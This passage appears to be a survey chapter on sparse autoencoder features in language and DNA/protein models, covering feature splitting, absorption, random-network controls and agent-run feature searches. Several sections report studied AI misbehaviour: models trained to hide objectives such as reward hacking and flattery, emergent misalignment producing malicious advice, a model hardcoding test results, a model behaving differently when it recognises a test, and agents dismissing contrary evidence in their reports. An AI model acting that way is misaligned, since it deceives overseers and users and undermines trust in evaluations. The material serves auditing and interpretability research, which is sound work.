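All these counts depend on what "the same feature" means. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that two features can have the same direction but never be active on the same text, if each covers half of the cases. They also prove that two features can always be active together but have directions at right angles. Both results hold even when the two dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. In practice, the two measures usually agree for features with similar directions. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues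 (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared two GPT-2 dictionaries and found that similarity in direction and similarity in activation were closely related (R² = 0.87) among features whose directional similarity was above 0.5. But even a dictionary that performs well overall may not have repeatable individual features, according to the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

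### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues mainly asked whether autoencoders find a complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. They took eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, all for one layer of GPT-2 Small, and added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If adding a feature improves the reconstruction, the smaller dictionary was missing information. The reconstruction gets worse when the new feature duplicates information the smaller dictionary already covered.

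Small dictionaries lacked some features found in larger ones. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure". The nearest features in the smallest dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3, and that dictionary's reconstruction is noticeably worse on text where the missing feature is active.

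A larger dictionary fills some gaps but also contains features that combine concepts. Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" by two directions at right angles, each present with strength 1. A small dictionary reconstructs a blue square from two features whose activations add up to 2. A larger one may have room for a "blue square" feature that points halfway between them and reconstructs the same vector alone, with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the combined feature has a lower activation penalty, so training favours it. With three colours and three shapes, the large dictionary could end up with nine pages for coloured shapes and none for "blue".

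To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It broke an "Albert Einstein" feature into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. When GPT-4o mini read the descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the feature's label from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But the second autoencoder explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so the listed parts don't fully account for the "Einstein" feature.

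Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is the correct one, and advise people to try several and use whichever suits the task. They studied two models, and none of their dictionaries was as large as Anthropic's. The lack of a correct size is less of a problem for browsing, since someone interested in San Francisco may be glad of the extra features for the city in Anthropic's largest dictionary. It is a serious problem for counting, because the share of a model's features that concern San Francisco then depends on the size chosen.

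Splitting also complicates the comparison of seeds. Suvorikova and colleagues consider an idealised case where one dictionary has a single feature and another divides it into pieces that are active on different texts. A piece with share s of the original feature's squared activation has an activation similarity of √s to it, so four equal pieces would each have a similarity of 0.5. A program that requires an activation similarity of 0.7 would report the feature as lost, although the four pieces together reproduce it exactly. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore let a feature's weight spread over several counterparts, which in this case gives each piece a quarter of the weight.

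### The word "short" and the letter S

Absorption is a more awkward failure for anyone who trusts labels. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) described and named it in *A is for Absorption*. They examined the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B using a property that is easy to check, the first letter of a word.

In a 16,000-feature dictionary for layer 3, feature 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. It is active on most of them but not on "short", although the model can spell "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active there instead.

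To find which features carried the information about the first letter, the team then set each active feature to zero and measured how much this lowered the model's preference for the right letter. On "short", feature 1085 had by far the largest effect. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, to recognise words starting with S. Feature 1085's direction has only about a fifth of feature 6510's similarity to the probe, but its activation on "short" is about five times as strong as 6510's typical activation, which makes up for the lower similarity. When they removed the probe's direction from feature 1085 and repeated the test, the effect disappeared, so the "short" feature had absorbed the information that the word starts with S.

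This happens for the same reason as in the blue square example. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so if the "short" feature already includes some of the S direction, the dictionary needs only one active feature instead of two. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data. The autoencoder recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When one occurred only together with another, the broader feature did not activate wherever the narrower one was active.

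Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing the size or sparsity did not remove it. A reader can't detect it from the examples on a feature's page. The researchers found the words the feature missed because they already knew which words start with S. Nobody has a comparable list for a label like "deceptive statements", and the statements that feature misses might be the ones that matter most.

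The best-known remedy is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests on the same kind of artificial data. It nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and each must rebuild the activations on its own. The smallest might be the first thousand features, and the next the first four thousand. If the smallest dictionary has a feature for "starts with S" but none for "short", the S feature must be active on "short", because nothing else in that dictionary can supply the letter.

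According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the design substantially reduces both absorption and splitting on SAEBench, a standard test suite, with little loss in reconstruction quality. But it does not guarantee that two runs with different seeds will learn the same features, so that problem remains largely unsolved. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) proposes organising features in graphs, and cites another method from the same year, C²R, that is meant to reduce splitting and absorption by making features consistent across samples.

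### Readable pages from a network that has learned nothing

Bricken and colleagues had included pages from a model with shuffled weights as a control, and found them visibly worse. Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran a similar check on larger models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Then they trained autoencoders on the trained and random versions, had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the labels by fuzzing.

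In the larger models, the two versions had very similar scores. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits what Bricken and colleagues had seen in a one-layer model. When Heap and colleagues fed a trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of a word, the scores dropped almost to chance, which shows that the test can produce low scores.

A random network still turns the word "nature" into much the same numbers each time, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for that word, and its label will be accurate. An accurate label therefore doesn't show that training created the feature. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activate each feature. In random models, most features responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained models, features in later layers responded to more varied tokens. A person reading the feature pages might well notice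 this difference, but the average label score doesn't reflect it. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in a trained model than in a random one.

Gerasimov and colleagues have since found that the share of features that recur across autoencoders trained with different seeds does distinguish trained models from random ones. This share fell sharply when the autoencoders were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, although the labels could still score well. Knowing that a feature recurs across seeds would therefore give readers a reason to trust its page that the label score doesn't provide.

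In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder rather than the language model. In one version, every feature's direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. These autoencoders scored about as well as normal ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for labels and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says Parisians speak.

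This result is limited evidence because the constraint still leaves training room to change the directions. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as 0.8 times the old direction plus 0.6 times a new one at right angles to it, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Training can therefore give it a similarity of up to 0.6 to a direction unrelated to its starting point, and the encoder is free to learn as usual. The stricter versions, which fixed either the directions or the encoder completely, did worse. At one setting they explained 58 and 60 percent of the variance, against 85 percent for a normal autoencoder. On editing facts, the version with fixed directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74. But in a test of recognising a concept, such as the language of a text, from a single feature, fixed random directions reached 0.70, the same as full training.

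The team also made artificial data from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them the most common ones. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43 percent, though it is among the less stable designs in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike real ones, so the percentages may not carry over to real models. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how people evaluate autoencoders, not the method itself.

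### Probes, prompts and unknown concepts

Some researchers have asked how useful features are compared with simpler tools. In Chanin and colleagues' test on first letters, no Gemma Scope dictionary had features that matched the linear probes. In March 2025, Google DeepMind reported negative results for autoencoders on detection tasks. AxBench found that steering worked better with simple baselines such as prompting, where the user asks the model for what they want. Korznikov and colleagues count these last two projects among a growing number of negative results.

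The comparison with probes is somewhat uneven. A probe learns from labelled examples of the exact concept, while an autoencoder learns without labels, so the user has to take whichever feature comes closest. Splitting and absorption make a close match even harder to find. In one dictionary, lowercase and uppercase L have separate features, so neither alone can recognise all words that start with L, but a classifier that uses both does much better. The results show that a person who has labelled examples and wants a detector should train a probe before looking for a feature page, but they don't show that the features are unreal.

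Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accept these results but argue that they concern the wrong kind of task. They find that the negative results all come from tasks such as detection and steering, where the user already knows the concept, while recent successes involve discovering unknown concepts. For example, an auditor may want to learn which unknown properties of a text bias a model's decisions, but nobody can label examples of a property they haven't thought of.

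This argument applies when a Neuronpedia visitor runs puzzling text through the model to see which features are active, or browses a map without a query. It doesn't apply when someone types "deception" into the label search, because that person already has the concept, and simpler methods tend to do better in that case.

Most of the failures described above matter less when features are used for discovery. If a feature suggests that a model treats invoices differently from letters, the researcher can test this on new invoices and letters, so it hardly matters that another seed would have missed the feature or that the feature doesn't activate on a few invoices. Missing features are still a problem, because researchers can't discover a concept through a dictionary that lacks it. The importance of random controls depends on the claim being made. Peng and colleagues mention finding concepts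 that predict health outcomes. If a pattern in medical notes really predicts an illness, it is useful even if a random network would also have revealed it. But if the claim is that the model has learned to use the pattern, finding the same feature in a random network is a serious reason to doubt it.

The argument also relies on a comparison with probes, which can't discover unknown concepts, so beating them at discovery proves little. A better comparison would give the same texts to a language model, ask it to list possible patterns, and count how many suggestions from each method hold up when tested.

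### How many matches are accidents

Discovery with a large dictionary has a cost of its own. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will fit a concept by chance, which may explain why random directions did so well at recognising concepts. The expected number of false matches left after a search and a check is

N × p × q,

where N is the number of features searched, p is the chance that an unrelated feature matches, and q is the share of false matches that also pass a check on new examples.

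If one feature in 100,000 matches a query by accident, a search of 50 million features returns 500 false matches. If a check on examples not used in the search rejects 99 percent of these false matches, five remain. If one genuine match also passes, the researcher has six candidates that look equally good.

A search limited to one model covers far fewer features. ConceptViz, for example, searches about 426,000 in Gemma-2-2B. At the same rate, that gives about 4 false matches before the check and 0.04 after it, so a single match that passes the check is much more likely to be genuine.

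A researcher can estimate p by repeating the search with randomly chosen sentences in place of the real ones and counting the matches. Rejecting 99 percent of false matches may take only seven new examples. If a false match has an even chance of being right on each one, it gets all seven right with probability 1/128, or about 0.8 percent.

That calculation assumes that the examples are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose a researcher is looking for a feature for medical uncertainty, and all the test sentences that express it come from hospital notes while all the others come from news reports. A feature for hospitals will pass the check however many sentences there are. The check also needs confident hospital notes and uncertain news reports.

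## From a feature page to a tested finding, 2024 to 2026

A feature that passes a check on new examples is a good candidate, but a researcher who wants to report a finding has more to do. The whole path from browsing to a result has six steps:

1. Search the database by label, by running text through the model, or by computing a score for every feature.
2. Cut the results down to a shortlist that a person can examine.
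3. Write down a prediction that could turn out wrong, such as "this feature is active whenever a text mentions a cat".
4. Check the prediction on fresh inputs, including some chosen to break it.
5. Change the feature's activation while the model runs and measure the effect on the output. A random direction of the same length serves as a control, because any large enough change will affect what a model writes.
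6. Compare the result with what someone could have learned without the database.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent, running on Claude Opus 5, that searched for a cat feature in Gemma 2 9B. One candidate activated at about 33 on sentences about cats. The agent then wrote texts that contained the letters "cat" but were not about cats. The candidate activated at 44 on "copycat killer" and 25 on "catalytic converter", so the agent rejected it and chose a feature that responds to the animal.

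The comparison at the end is easy to leave out because a finding can be true without it, but it is the only step that shows whether the database was worth searching. For example, the baseball patch found with Activation Atlas worked, but much less well than computer-optimised patches.

A result is evidence that public browsing is useful only if someone found the component by browsing a site like Neuronpedia. Developers also have private browsers for their own models, and many teams use a program to rank all the features, then read only the top-ranked pages.

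### A hidden objective and four teams

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue an objective without revealing it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Four teams with different levels of access tried to identify the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them succeeded.

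It is unclear from that count how much feature search contributed, because four teams are too few to separate the effect of one tool from differences in skill or luck. Nobody can repeat the game with people who already know the answer, either.

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead of human teams, because an agent can start over as often as needed. They trained each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one extra tool. At the end of a run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

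For the feature tool, the researchers ran 50 general prompts through the model and used an autoencoder from Goodfire to list the 50 most active features at every token. A language model then removed the tokens whose features had no common theme. The agent read the remaining lists rather than using a feature browser.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with chat alone, and the feature list added little for any type of model. The best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts and collected the answers. One of these tools, which makes the model being tested continue raw text outside the chat format, raised the success rate to 58 percent.

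The feature list did help with one behaviour, a bias against regulating AI, in a model of the type that was easiest to audit:

| Tool given to the agent | Runs that found the bias |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 1 of 16 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 8 of 16 |
| Activation oracle (a model that describes activations in words) | 14 of 16 |
| Forced openings for the model's answers, written by a second model | 15 of 16 |
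| Text completion, with prompts by a second model | 15 of 16 |

The list included features for AI governance and for criticism of government, so the agent questioned the model about AI policy until the bias appeared. Sheshadri and colleagues picked this case to show that a tool can help. A gain of this size on one of 56 models raises the average by less than one percentage point.

Another model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The agent's shortlist of features for this model included a good clue, a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of testing for the cheat, and it never reached the right prediction. A person or a more capable agent might have done better with the same list, and Sheshadri and colleagues think tool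 design may matter less as agents improve.

### From 2.1 million features to ten

OpenAI's work on "misaligned persona" features began with a known problem called emergent misalignment. If developers fine-tune a model (train it further on a small dataset) on insecure code or bad advice, it may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, and the model then suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

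To find out what had changed inside the model, the team used a private autoencoder with 2.1 million features. For each feature i, a program computed

Δ_i = (average activation after fine-tuning) − (average activation before)

on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the misalignment. The team kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases, steered GPT-4o with each, and selected the ten that produced the most misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to 10 percent or less. They read the top-activating examples only after that. Feature 10, numbered by its place in the ranking, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and they called it "toxic persona".

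Someone searching the labels for the source of malicious answers would probably have missed several of the ten, because their labels include "understatement", "first person narrative" and "misc. fiction/narration".

Wang and colleagues selected the ten features because they caused misalignment in GPT-4o, so that effect isn't an independent test. Steering in the opposite direction reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models, which is better evidence. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm did cause factual errors.

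The rise in the toxic persona feature's activation distinguished every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. The team also fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad data. The feature became more active when only 5 percent of the data was bad, while the model's misalignment score was still zero. The score rose above zero at 25 percent bad data for health advice and 75 percent for code. A developer who monitored the feature would therefore have had an earlier warning than one who only tested the model's answers.

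The team ranked features by how much their activity increased, so they could not find any whose activity had fallen. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported the same procedure with features ranked by how much their activity fell. The feature with the largest drop is most active on explanatory web pages and, in chats, on the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Strengthening it brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1 percent in all the misaligned models.

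It is unclear whether Wang and colleagues needed features to learn this. They say they made faster progress with features than with simpler ways of finding directions, but this is their own judgement and they didn't measure it. The idea of a persona was also available from ordinary text, since a reasoning model they trained to write insecure code sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning. The most practical remedy, a short fine-tuning on secure code, removed nearly all the misalignment and didn't need features.

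They also acknowledge that this was an easy case for an audit, because they already knew the behaviour, had prompts that triggered it, and could compare the model before and after a brief change. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three for sarcastic characters were still among the top 100. But the steering test requires a known behaviour to measure, so someone who didn't know what to look for would have had to recognise these features by reading through the list.

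### Persona features that anyone can open

Andy Arditi looked for similar features in two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. He fine-tuned each on bad medical advice and calculated how its average activation vector had changed. He then ranked a layer's 131,072 features by the cosine similarity of their directions to this change, and kept the top 200.

This work relied more on reading than OpenAI's did. Claude labelled the 200 features and rated how relevant each was to misalignment. A program then measured how steering with each one changed the model's answers to 32 two-way questions. Arditi used these results while inspecting the features by hand, and picked ten for each model. One Llama feature, number 87027 in layer 11, is active on prompts that ask a chatbot to play an evil alter ego. Steering with it made the model propose mass destruction in answer to a harmless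 question. Setting the ten features to zero considerably reduced the rate of misaligned answers but did not eliminate them, and the answers remained coherent.

As a control, Arditi also fine-tuned a model on good medical advice. The same features also rose in that model, though by less, which surprised him. A rise in an "evil" feature therefore does not by itself show that the training data were bad.

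The autoencoders went online in September 2025, and Neuronpedia's *Llama3.1-8B-IT (Instruct)* page lets visitors search by label or by running text through the model. Arditi had found the features months earlier, so the public browser let other people examine them but played no part in the discovery. Visitors also see less than Arditi did, because the public pages show examples only from general training text. Claude had read chat conversations as well, so a visitor may not find the prompts about evil alter egos that explain a label.

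The examples for a persona feature can also suggest the wrong cause of a model's malicious behavior. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traced such features in four open models to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from this material caused emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on the documents themselves did not. The wording or format of the training text seems to matter as well as its subject, which a list of top-activating passages would not reveal.

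### Features of texts instead of models

Researchers can also use sparse autoencoders to study a collection of texts rather than a language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) built HypotheSAEs, a program that looks for concepts that predict an outcome, such as how many readers click on a headline. The same five people wrote *Position*, which argues that autoencoders are best at discovering unknown concepts, and their experiments with HypotheSAEs directly test that argument.

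HypotheSAEs turns every text into a vector of 1,536 numbers and trains a small autoencoder, with about a thousand features, on these vectors. A regression then selects the 20 features that together best predict the outcome. For each selected feature, GPT-4o reads texts on which it is strongly or weakly active and writes a label, such as "asks a question directly to the reader". Each label becomes a hypothesis about the outcome.

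A feature can predict clicks well while its label predicts nothing, if the label is a poor description. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on this loss. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a property, where outcomes lie between 0 and 1. Then

S(label) ≥ S(feature) − (1 − m)/q,

where m is the smaller of the label's precision and recall, and q is the share of texts without the feature or the share without the labelled concept, whichever is smaller. Suppose that S(feature) is 0.30 and q is 0.95. If m is 0.9, the label must have a difference of at least 0.30 − 0.105, or about 0.19. If m is 0.5, as it was for the high-scoring neuron labels that Huang and colleagues tested, the right-hand side is negative and the formula guarantees nothing.

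The researchers tested HypotheSAEs on headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. GPT-4o-mini read texts that the program had not used and marked which of the 20 hypotheses applied to each. A hypothesis passed if it helped predict the outcome in a regression that also included the other 19, at a significance threshold of 0.0025 (0.05/20). The researchers applied the same test to the three other methods in the table.

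| Method | Source of the hypotheses | Passed, out of 60 | Cost for the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | Autoencoder features | 45 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | Neurons of a small network trained on the outcome | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | Clusters of similar texts | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | A language model that reads labelled examples | 20 | $11.02 |

This is the strongest comparison in any of these cases because it includes a language model that simply proposes patterns. It was not quite even, because HypoGeniC used GPT-4o-mini to propose its hypotheses, while HypotheSAEs used the more capable GPT-4o to write its labels. Both models are now old, and a current one might propose better hypotheses by itself.

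Movva and colleagues also compared their results with another team's earlier study of the same data, which had used a language model to find five hypotheses about headlines and human annotators to check them. Together, those five hypotheses scored 0.59 at predicting which headline did better, where guessing scores 0.5. Adding the 15 successful hypotheses from HypotheSAEs raised the score to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant alongside the earlier five.

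The website Upworthy had shown readers one of two headlines at random, so a difference in clicks was due to the headline. But two headlines usually differ in several ways, so although those that mention surprise got more clicks, surprise may not have been the reason. Testing this would require showing new readers pairs of headlines that differ only in whether they mention surprise. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) partly addresses this problem by accounting for other factors, chosen by the researcher, when selecting the features.

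People can use the same approach to study what language models write. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* treats features as tags on texts and compares the tags in different models' answers. It found that Grok 4 stated its assumptions more often than other leading models. As in HypotheSAEs, a program computed which features mattered, so nobody had to browse a database for them.

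### Features in system cards

AI companies usually publish a system card with each new model, describing how they tested it. In 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* included a long section on the model's internal representations. The section covers how these changed during training, and experiments that suppressed the representations involved in recognising when it is being tested.

Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that some features were active on a series of emails meant to trick the model into blackmail, which suggested that the model represented the situation as artificial. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Even then, it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

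The intervention provided evidence that the model's answers alone could not. Good behaviour in a test is less reassuring if it depends partly on the model recognising the test. The size of the effect is harder to interpret because suppressing features can also damage a model in other ways. Suppressing unrelated directions by the same amount would show how much of the extra misbehaviour comes from such damage.

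In 2026 Anthropic also used features to monitor training, according to *Section 4b*, a page of third-party notes on its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. An automated pipeline identified features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and distress, and regularly sampled transcripts from the later stages of training. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same set of notes, gives "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion" as examples of feature labels, and says Anthropic used gradients to estimate which features had affected the output, much as attribution graphs do.

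These are second-hand accounts of the Mythos work, and they don't show how often a flagged transcript contained real misbehaviour. Anthropic used private autoencoders in both cases.

### Leaving the search to an AI agent

The agent that rejected the "copycat" feature was one of ten that Tan and colleagues tested. In each of 20 tasks, an agent got a description of a concept, such as Portuguese text or tax filing, and had to find the best feature for it among 131,072 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The agents had no internet access, so they could not use Neuronpedia. Instead, they wrote their own texts, and a tool returned the most active features or measured candidates that the agents named.

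For each concept, Tan and colleagues also had an expert feature, which came either from Neuronpedia's steering presets or from a comparison of texts with and without the concept. They scored every feature in three ways. Prominence compares the feature's average activation rank on relevant texts with the expert feature's rank. Selectivity is 100 if every relevant text activates the feature more than any irrelevant text does, and 0 if the feature separates the two groups no better than chance. Steering measures how much more the output expresses the concept when the feature is used to steer the model than it does with no steering or with a random direction, whichever is higher.

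| Chosen by | Prominence | Selectivity | Steering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |

The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features active on the right texts, but much worse at finding features that change the output. Part of the gap in steering may come from the experts' use of steering presets, which were presumably chosen because they worked. The prominence score also favours the experts, because it uses their feature as the standard.

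For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a feature that ranked, on average, about 49 times as far down the list as the expert feature. The chosen feature scored only 4 for prominence but 88.8 for steering, slightly above the expert feature's 85.

Some agents designed a good test and then misread the result. Claude Opus 5 submitted a feature for Portuguese even though the feature had been more active on the English control sentence (4.5) than on the Portuguese one (3.8). GLM-5.2 was looking for a feature for clinical symptoms, and its candidate had an activation of 70 on a medical history without any symptoms. The agent dismissed this as negligible in its report and submitted the feature, which probably responds to the format of clinical documents. Testing more texts didn't guarantee a better choice either. Sol wrote an average of 115 per task and Kimi K3 wrote 39, but Kimi K3 had the higher average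 score.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent that investigates what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output. Its descriptions of output effects scored 38.9 percentage points higher than an existing method's, and it chose features for steering better than a filter based on output scores did. Audits of whole models show less sign of progress. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that current tools for examining a model's internals don't give AI agents clear gains.

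The expert features in the benchmark by Tan and colleagues are the closest thing to evidence for public browsing, since some were already available as presets on Neuronpedia. A visitor who opens one of these presets benefits from somebody else's search, but the presets don't show how often a new search on the site will find an equally good feature.

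## Feature atlases of biological models, 2024 to 2026

Feature labels are harder to check in biological models than in language models. Anyone who reads Portuguese can judge whether the label "Portuguese text" fits a feature's top-activating examples, but a DNA model's examples are long strings of A, C, G and T. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* points out that even experts struggle to read DNA directly, and the amino acid sequences of proteins are no easier.

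For decades, biologists have recorded which stretches of DNA are genes, which parts of a protein bind zinc, and which genes work together in a cell. A program can compare a feature with these records, much as Bau and colleagues compared image neurons with labelled pixels, so nobody has to make sense of the examples first. People who study language models mostly lack such records.

### Features drawn along a bacterial genome

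Evo 2 is a model from Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, that predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence. According to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), its training data contained 9 trillion letters. In February 2025, Arc Institute and the interpretability company Goodfire presented a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features for layer 26 of 32 in the smaller version of the model. Goodfire had tried several layers and concentrated on this one because its features looked the most biologically interesting on a first inspection. This was a sensible choice for a browser, but it makes the features a poor guide to how much of the whole model deals with recognisable biology.

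A genome browser suits a DNA model because the model's inputs have known positions in a genome. Evo 2's public viewer draws a feature's activation as a track along a bacterial genome, next to the annotated genes. One stretch of the *E. coli* genome contains a gene called *tufB* and a cluster of genes for tRNAs, small molecules that help build proteins. One feature is active on the tRNA genes. Two others are active within *tufB*, one where the protein coils into helices and the other where it folds into flat sheets. Evo 2 was trained only on DNA, yet these activations follow the shape of the protein, though the researchers compared them with a structure predicted by another model, AlphaFold 3, rather than a measured one.

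Arc Institute says the viewer shows features that correspond to known genomic concepts, ranked by how accurately they classify those concepts. Visitors therefore can't use it to browse features that match no known concept.

### Scoring a feature against an annotation

The usual measure of this accuracy is the F1 score, which combines precision (here the share of the feature's active positions that have the annotation) and recall (the share of annotated positions on which the feature is active):

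F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the tRNA genes in a genome cover 1,000 letters, and a feature is active on 800 letters, 600 of them inside those genes. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6, and its F1 is about 0.67. If the genome is a million letters long, a feature active on every letter has perfect recall, but its precision is 0.001 and its F1 is about 0.002.

A very specific feature can score almost as badly when each position is scored separately. Simon and Zou (2024) studied ESM-2, a protein model that treats each amino acid as a token, in *InterPLM*. One of its features is active at two positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. The feature had perfect precision on the 45 recombinases in the test set. But the annotated region is hundreds of amino acids long, so recall was only 0.011 and F1 was about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore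 calculate recall by region, and count a region as found if the feature is active anywhere in it. This raises both recall and F1 to 1. Goodfire used the same adjusted score for Evo 2.

The adjustment is reasonable, but it changes what a high score means. An F1 of 1 shows that the feature is active somewhere in every annotated recombinase and nowhere outside them. The feature may represent the function of those two positions, which the annotation doesn't label, rather than recombinases in general.

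Simon and Zou published their features on a website, also called InterPLM, that covers all six layers of a small ESM-2 model. Visitors can sort features by how many proteins activate them, or by whether the active positions are close together along the chain or only in the folded protein. They can also look for features that match concepts from Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept with an F1 above 0.5, whereas no layer had more than 46 neurons that did.

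These counts exaggerate the difference, because each layer has 320 neurons and about 10,000 features. At best, about 25 percent of features and 14 percent of neurons matched a concept. Features matched 143 different concepts and neurons only 15, which is a more impressive difference, although having more features also gives more chances of a match. Simon and Zou answered this objection by training an autoencoder on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. None of its features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, although hundreds responded to a single type of amino acid. Scores against biological annotations therefore easily distinguished the trained model from the random one, at least for this small model, whereas Heap and colleagues had found that automatic label scores could hardly do so for language models.

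*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, made a similar comparison for Evo 2 using annotations of human DNA. Features were more interpretable than the model's raw activations for 42 of 55 concepts, and 26 had an F1 above 0.7. Autoencoders trained on several species and on longer stretches of DNA recovered more of the human annotations, so a low score may be due to the autoencoder even if Evo 2 represents the concept well.

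### A feature for viruses in bacterial DNA

Feature 19746 has had the most thorough outside test of any Evo 2 feature. It is active on prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome. The Evo 2 team found it by comparing activations across 100 bacterial genomes, between stretches that the program geNomad had marked as viral and the DNA around them.

The feature is also active on CRISPR spacers, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep from past infections. When the team scrambled the letters of the spacers, the activation pattern stayed the same, so the feature must rely on something else, probably the repeated DNA between the spacers. Someone looking only at the track might wrongly conclude that the feature responds to the viral sequence.

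The team then looked at three places where the feature was highly active but geNomad had marked no virus. They found genes typical of prophages, including integrases, which insert DNA into a genome. This makes an unrecorded prophage plausible, but other kinds of mobile DNA also have integrases, and the team did not test the three places in the lab.

*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the feature on 80 genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it was active almost only on the prophages, but in others it was weakly active throughout or active in places unrelated to prophages. On the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is guessing, the feature scored 0.636, a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and geNomad scored about 0.79. A single feature did nearly as well as the classifier, which is good evidence that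 its label is broadly right, though geNomad is the better tool for finding prophages.

Lindsey and colleagues also scanned the same genomes with several DNA models and collected 305 regions that at least two models had flagged but were missing from the reference list. After reviewing the genes in each region, they classified 22 as likely prophages and 92 as possible ones. The other 191 had only weak signs of a virus, looked like other mobile DNA, or were unlikely to be viral. These regions did not come specifically from feature 19746, so the proportions may differ for its unannotated hits.

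The review reexamined the sequence but did not include an experiment. To confirm an intact prophage, a biologist could damage the bacterium's DNA, which often causes prophages to leave the genome and multiply, and then sequence any virus particles that appear. Finding the flagged region in those particles would confirm that the prophage is intact. Failing to find it would be weaker evidence, because many prophages have lost the genes they need to leave the genome.

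### Cell models and gene regulation

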